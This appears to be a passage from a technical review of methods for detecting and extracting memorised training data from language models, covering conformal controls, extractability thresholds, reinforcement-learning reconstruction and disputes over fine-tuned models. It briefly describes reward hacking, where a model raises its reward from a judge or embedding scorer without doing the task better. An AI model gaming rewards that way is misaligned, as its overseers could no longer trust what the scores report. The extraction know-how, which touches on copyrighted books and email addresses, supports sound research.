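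The researchers had to remove quotations from the controls before setting the thresholds. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Llama has almost certainly memorised. Keeping these lines would have raised the threshold so far that little of *The Hunger Games* could pass. They did not remove quotations from the books they were testing, so some of the coverage may come from famous lines that the model learned elsewhere. The model would have memorised those lines, but that wouldn't show it had trained on the book being tested.

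This method does not have a guaranteed false-positive rate. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not independent samples. The threshold also rests on a single control book, and another novel by the same author might contain a more predictable passage. But the results don't depend much on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues required probabilities 100,000 times as high, coverage fell only to 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

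### Memorised but practically impossible to extract

At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of seeing the suffix would take about 3 × 10²¹ samples. A thousand samples per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

- Its score is above the threshold set by matched controls, which is evidence that the model has memorised it.
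- A fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

They take "almost certainly" to mean a 95% chance and use 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic budget. A suffix must then have a probability of at least 0.003%. Exact suffixes that meet this standard cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Allowing up to five token edits raises the figure to 18.7%. At least half of the book is therefore in passages that Llama has memorised by this measure but that nobody could realistically obtain by sampling from these prefixes. The budget applies to each prefix separately, so obtaining 12.3% of the book would take more than 100,000 attempts in total.

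The second condition allows methods other than sampling if they take a similar amount of compute. Beam search, which takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples per prefix, recovered exact suffixes covering 10.4% of the book. Some of these suffixes, covering 1.8% of the book, would probably not have appeared in 100,000 samples.

The first condition addresses a common objection to extraction, that a system that samples at random will eventually produce any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, choosing 50 tokens uniformly at random would produce a given suffix with a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁰. The threshold of 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code* is much higher because it allows for everything the model can predict about an unseen thriller by the same author. A suffix with a probability of 0.003% is about 10¹⁶ times as likely as that threshold.

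### Finding good controls

The test is reliable only if the controls are as predictable as the tested texts and were not in the training data. Using less predictable controls sets the threshold too low, which produces too many false positives. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorised texts.

The second error is safer for someone who wants to avoid false accusations, but it can be large. Twelve of the 5,000 Wikipedia controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing these twelve raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate Cooper and colleagues could use, about 0.02%.

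Choosing controls by date makes contamination less likely, but the controls then differ in subject matter, which is how blind classifiers did so well on earlier benchmarks. Articles about earlier events can be easier for a model to predict even if it wasn't trained on them, as may have happened with GPT-4o on WikiMIA-24. This could produce false claims of memorisation for short suffixes containing names or dates, but it is a less likely explanation for 50 consecutive correct tokens.

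Some texts have no closely comparable controls. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues consider this acceptable if the tester says so and makes a correspondingly weaker claim. Developers can get much better controls from a random split, like the Pile's, if they also check it for near-duplicates.

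### Controls for best-of-N scores

The conformal test works with any score, including the average or the best of N similarity scores, but the tester has to sample as many continuations for each control as for the tested text. Suppose the tester compares the best of 32 continuations for an unseen text with 99 controls that have only one continuation each. If all 131 scores come from the same distribution, the highest belongs to the tested text with probability 32/131, so the false-positive rate is 24% instead of 1%. Sampling 32 continuations for each control restores the 1% rate but requires 3,168 continuations for the controls alone.

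The same applies to the bmc@5 coverage score, which Cooper criticised for its lack of controls. The score comes from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which sampled 100 continuations for every excerpt of a book, producing about 100 times as much text as the book. The paper counted every run of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book, then pooled the matches. The prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could also build a matching phrase from words in its prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single continuation reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt. Any control book would therefore need the same kind of summaries and 100 continuations per excerpt.

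Similarity scores need controls even when N is 1. The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes a test in which the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg books into the training data between one and 128 times. The models' continuations had a ROUGE-L score of about 0.18. Passages that the developers never inserted scored about the same, so a score of 0.18 is not by itself evidence of recall.

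For embedding scores, the controls should also cover subjects about as familiar to the model as that of the tested text. Otherwise a continuation could score higher than every control just because its subject is more familiar to the model, and the tester might mistake this for memorisation of the text.

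## Can further training make a model reproduce more?

Extraction tests normally leave the model unchanged, but Yin and colleagues train it further before testing it. They hypothesize that a model's weights hold traces of its training texts that are too weak to show up in ordinary samples. If they reward the model for reconstructing texts, these traces should help it improve more on texts it was originally trained on than on other texts.

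There is some reason to think further training can make a model reproduce more. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) further trained saved versions of OLMo 2 7B on arithmetic problems. Two versions started at 3.5% accuracy, but after the same training their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Models that perform equally badly can therefore differ greatly in how much ability further training brings out.

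### Rewarding reconstructions

The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, receives a reward for each, and changes so that well-rewarded outputs become more probable. The tester puts all the texts under test into one pool, without saying which are members, and splits each into a prefix and a true suffix. There are then four steps:

1. Sample 32 continuations from each prefix.
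2. Compare each continuation with eight suffixes: the true one and seven distractors, which are suffixes of other texts in the pool. The reward is the highest of the eight similarity scores.
3. Update the model so that continuations with above-average rewards for their prefix become more probable and the others less probable.
4. After 30 to 200 updates, sample again and score the new continuations against the true suffix.

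The rewards measure shared wording, using n-gram set coverage alone or averaged with token-set overlap and the longest common subsequence. For continuation i, the size and direction of the update depend on

(rᵢ − mean of the rewards for this prefix) / standard deviation of those rewards

If four continuations earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the mean is 0.2, so the last becomes more probable and the first two less.

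The distractors are meant to limit what the model can learn from the reward. Rewarding only similarity to the true suffix might train the model to reproduce every text in the pool, including the non-members. Because a continuation can also earn a reward by resembling a distractor, the reward gives less information about which suffix belongs to which prefix.

An adaptive variant also uses a prior estimate, p, of how likely each text is to be a member. Yin and colleagues derive p from the model's token probabilities, for example with Min-K%. The expected reward is

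p × (best match among all eight suffixes) + (1 − p) × (best match among the seven distractors)

Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.5 to the true suffix and 0.2 to the closest distractor. The expected reward is 0.47 if p is 0.9, and 0.23 if p is 0.1. Because the update formula cancels out the overall size of the rewards, a low p shifts weight from resemblance to the true suffix to resemblance to the distractors, rather than simply weakening the training.

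### Detection before and after training

The table compares AUROC for plain sampling with AUROC after training. The last column gives the best result from methods that use token probabilities without further training.

| Texts and model | Plain sampling | After training | After adaptive training | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA, Llama 2 7B | 0.736 | 0.762 | 0.784 | 0.633 |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard, Qwen2 7B | 0.543 | 0.591 | 0.606 | 0.506 |
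| Scientific papers, Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.815 | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.711 |
| Olympia Math, Tulu 2 7B | 0.595 | 0.671 | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| AIME, Tulu 2 7B | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Aya, Tulu 3 8B | 0.613 | 0.659 | 0.665 | 0.680 |
| WildChat, Tulu 3 8B | 0.569 | 0.652 | 0.656 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.904 | 0.984 | – | 0.706 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash solutions, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.808 | 0.852 | – | 0.817 |

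Training improved on plain sampling in every row. The last two rows concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. (The paper's text gives slightly different AUROCs for these rows, 0.970 and 0.869.)

A much simpler method, which compares the model's token probabilities with those of the base model it was built from, did about as well as further training on Olympia Math, Aya and WildChat. These are also the three sets whose members and non-members do not come from different periods or authors. Further training showed its clearest advantages on the other sets, where something besides memorisation could separate the two groups.

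Each AIME test uses only 16 members and 16 non-members, so an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.08. Averaging over several random draws helps only partly, because all the draws come from the same 30 non-member problems.

The method also requires permission to change the model's weights and far more computing than sampling does. In some runs the AUROC peaked early and then fell, and someone who doesn't know which texts are members would have no obvious way to tell when to stop training.

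### Which reward works best?

Yin and colleagues compared their wording-based reward with two alternatives on AIME, without the distractors. Training with the wording-based reward gave an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.788 when a language model judged the outputs and 0.769 when the reward was embedding similarity. The AUROC without training was 0.748.

They attribute the order to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to raise its reward without doing the task better. An embedding model or a judge is easier to exploit than a count of shared phrases. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison used a single draw of 32 problems, which is too small a sample to establish the order. Each figure is also the mean of the five similarity measures with the highest AUROCs, and choosing those measures after seeing the labels makes every figure better than it would be in practice.

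Rewarding a model for matching the wording doesn't guarantee a faithful reconstruction either. In one AIME problem, a bus brings more people to a party, and the correct answer is that 154 adults are there afterwards. The trained model reproduced some phrases from the solution, but it concluded that there were no adults and wrote "Therefore, the answer is 0" twice. Much of the shared wording is about the bus and the fractions of adults, which were already in the prefix because it included the problem.

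### The average rises more than the best

Further training usually raised the average of the 32 scores much more than the highest one. The table gives the percentages for members after training, with the change from plain sampling in brackets. It uses the adaptive variant except for the two distillation sets, which had no adaptive variant and only 16 continuations per prefix.

| Texts | Average coverage | Best coverage | Average cosine | Best cosine |
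|---|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | 2.4 (+0.9) | 5.7 (+0.8) | 83.9 (+1.2) | 89.0 (−0.6) |
| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | 6.0 (−1.6) | 16.1 (−0.6) | 82.3 (+0.7) | 88.4 (+0.5) |
| Scientific papers | 5.0 (+2.6) | 9.5 (+1.4) | 84.3 (+0.9) | 87.5 (−0.1) |
| Olympia Math | 10.9 (+5.9) | 15.3 (+3.6) | 88.8 (+1.5) | 91.5 (−0.7) |
| AIME | 11.9 (+6.2) | 17.2 (+2.5) | 88.9 (+3.8) | 91.9 (+0.1) |
| Aya | 47.4 (+23.5) | 47.8 (+7.8) | 88.9 (+4.0) | 89.2 (−1.2) |
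| WildChat | 40.4 (+16.4) | 42.6 (+8.9) | 91.4 (+1.9) | 92.0 (−0.9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 solutions | 47.7 (+25.4) | 48.6 (+13.7) | 97.5 (+1.9) | 97.6 (+0.2) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash solutions | 28.3 (+10.8) | 32.8 (+5.4) | 95.6 (+1.9) | 96.4 (+0.2) |

On Aya, the average and the best are almost equal after training, so the model must be producing nearly the same continuation all 32 times it samples from a prefix. This helps someone who samples once, but it means best-of-N adds little. The best embedding similarity fell on five of the nine sets, probably because less varied samples include fewer unusually close matches.

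Some of this change would have happened without training, because Yin and colleagues sampled the original model at temperature 1.0 and the trained one at 0.7, reasoning that exploration was no longer needed after training. A lower temperature makes continuations more alike, which brings the average and the best closer together. It can also raise the average. Suppose the model gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. It produces all 20 correct tokens in 1.2% of samples at temperature 1.0, and in about 7.5% at 0.7. Sampling the original model at 0.7 as well would have shown how much of the change came from training.

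Detection can improve even when the model reproduces less. On WikiMIA 2024 Hard, the basic variant cut average coverage of members from 7.6% to 4.3% and best coverage from 16.7% to 7.0%, yet the AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.591. AUROC depends on how members rank against non-members, while these coverage figures describe only members. A rise in member coverage therefore doesn't show that the model remembered anything, because coverage of non-members might have risen just as much.

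### Does the training reveal or teach?

One objection is that the reward gives the model information about the true suffix. Suppose the suffix includes an unusual word to which the model gives a probability of 5%. The word has an 81% chance of appearing in at least one of 32 continuations. Continuations that include it tend to receive slightly higher rewards, so training makes the word more probable, whether or not the model had ever seen the text. Over many updates, the model could learn parts of an unseen text.

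This kind of teaching is limited because the model can be rewarded only for words it produces. If the word had a probability of one in a million, 100 updates with 32 samples each would almost never include it. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to amplify what is already fairly likely. If the model had trained on the text and gave the word a probability of 30%, many of the first samples would include it, and the model could improve sooner.

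Yin and colleagues rely on this property, citing earlier research that found reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing behaviour and adds little information. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the texts in the pool. The AUROC fell as fine-tuning continued, but rose under reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning presumably teaches the model the non-members too, which closes the gap between them and the members.

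The distractors are a weaker defence. A prefix usually reveals the subject of a text, so even for a non-member, a continuation tends to be closer to the true suffix than to seven suffixes from other texts. When it is, the reward is the same as it would be without distractors. The distractors help more on WikiMIA 2024 Hard, where one of the seven comes from another version of the same article.

The better argument is that members gained more than non-members. In the basic variant, the reward is computed the same way for both groups, so it gives the model no information about which texts are members. A higher AUROC must therefore reflect a difference that existed between the groups before the extra training, but memorisation is only one such difference.

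In BookMIA, the non-members are newer books than the members. The scientific papers used as members date from April 2023 or earlier and the non-members from 2025, while the AIME members are problems from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members are from 2025. A model may reconstruct older material more easily because it was trained on more text from that period. The results on paraphrased texts are consistent with this. When the researchers reworded the texts before testing, the AUROC of the adaptive variant fell only from 0.784 to 0.745 on the books and from 0.924 to 0.903 on the papers. Either the model has memorized the content as well as the wording, or part of the signal does not come from training on these particular texts.

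An earlier method shows how much the results of further training can depend on the dates of the texts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a few texts that they couldn't have seen, then measured how much the perplexity of other texts fell. It fell more for non-members, presumably because the model had more to learn about them, so here a large drop points to a non-member. On WikiMIA, which separates members from non-members by date, the method raised the AUROC of Min-K% from 0.62 to 0.91 for OPT 6.7B. On the Pile, where dates are less informative, the best average over 20 subsets was only about 0.62, up from about 0.50.

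The distillation results have a different problem, which is that the members and non-members came from different models. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on solutions written by either DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and used the other model's solutions to the same problems as non-members. The reward was the similarity to whichever solution was closer, so it did not favour the member. But the two teachers write differently, and a student will pick up its teacher's style. The AUROC of 0.984 is therefore good evidence that the test can identify which teacher trained the student, but not that it can identify particular solutions. Showing that would require using DeepSeek-R1 solutions that the student had not seen as non-members.

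Olympia Math is the best controlled of these tests, because the researchers split the problems at random and fine-tuned the model on one part. The rise from 0.595 to 0.705 is the strongest evidence that further training brings out memorisation. But the model had seen these texts shortly before, so the result is weak evidence about a page it saw only once in pre-training.

### Training without giving away the answer

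A reward that contains no information about the answer would avoid the objection. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied random rewards, which improved the scores of Qwen2.5 models on the maths benchmark MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model completed any problems exactly on a benchmark newer than both. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on freshly generated arithmetic, so Wu and colleagues conclude that the rewards had only helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

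Mao and colleagues found a case that this explanation doesn't cover. One version of OLMo 2 improved by an average of 26.8 percentage points under random rewards on synthetic problems, which it could not have memorised. The effect was erratic, with four of the eight runs producing most of that gain and average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points across twelve versions of the model. Still, it shows that further training can bring out general skill as well as memory. Running the reconstruction method with random rewards as a control would show how much of the improvement in detection depends on having the true suffix in the reward.

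Another solution is to train on some texts and test on others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) did this with facts that developers had tried to make Llama 3 8B unlearn. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, so unlearning had evidently hidden most of the facts without removing them.

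The same design would suit extraction. A tester could reward the model for reconstructing half of the pool, then compare members with non-members in the other half, whose suffixes never entered the reward. If reconstruction still improved more for members, and the two groups were well matched, the difference could not be due to the reward teaching the model the suffixes.

Training on other texts can also supply part of an answer by accident. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text containing email addresses that each appeared only once. They couldn't extract some addresses soon after the model had trained on them, but could after it had trained on different text. They then removed later passages that contained the names in those addresses and repeated the training. Of 177 such addresses,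 167 were no longer extractable. The later text had made it possible to extract addresses memorized earlier, apparently by repeating the names in them.

### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can restore recall of earlier training data, even in models aligned to behave as chatbots. The tested text must come from that earlier training and not from the fine-tuning data, or the test would only measure what the model has just learned. Rewarding a model for matching the tested text falls between training on that text and training on other data, since the model never receives the text but its reward depends on it.

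*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the study whose coverage score Cooper criticised, argues that fine-tuning activates recall of copyrighted books. Cooper accepts that the study's longest copied passages, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extractions, but disputes the much larger coverage figures, which reach 85% to 90% of a book.

One of the study's controls shows why these figures are hard to interpret. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on synthetic stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest passage copied in a single output stayed at 18 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes extraction in this control as near zero, which is fair if only long passages count. But Cooper points out that 19.4% coverage can't count as near zero in a control and also mean that a model has memorised a fifth of a book. Coverage could have risen because the model became better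 at writing novel-like prose from the summaries in its prompts.

Fine-tuning changes the scores of unseen texts too, so the conformal test of Cooper and colleagues would need the same further training for each control as for the tested text. If the reward depends on the tested text, it must depend on each control in the same way. Otherwise a non-member could score above all 99 controls because it was the only text the model had been trained to reproduce.
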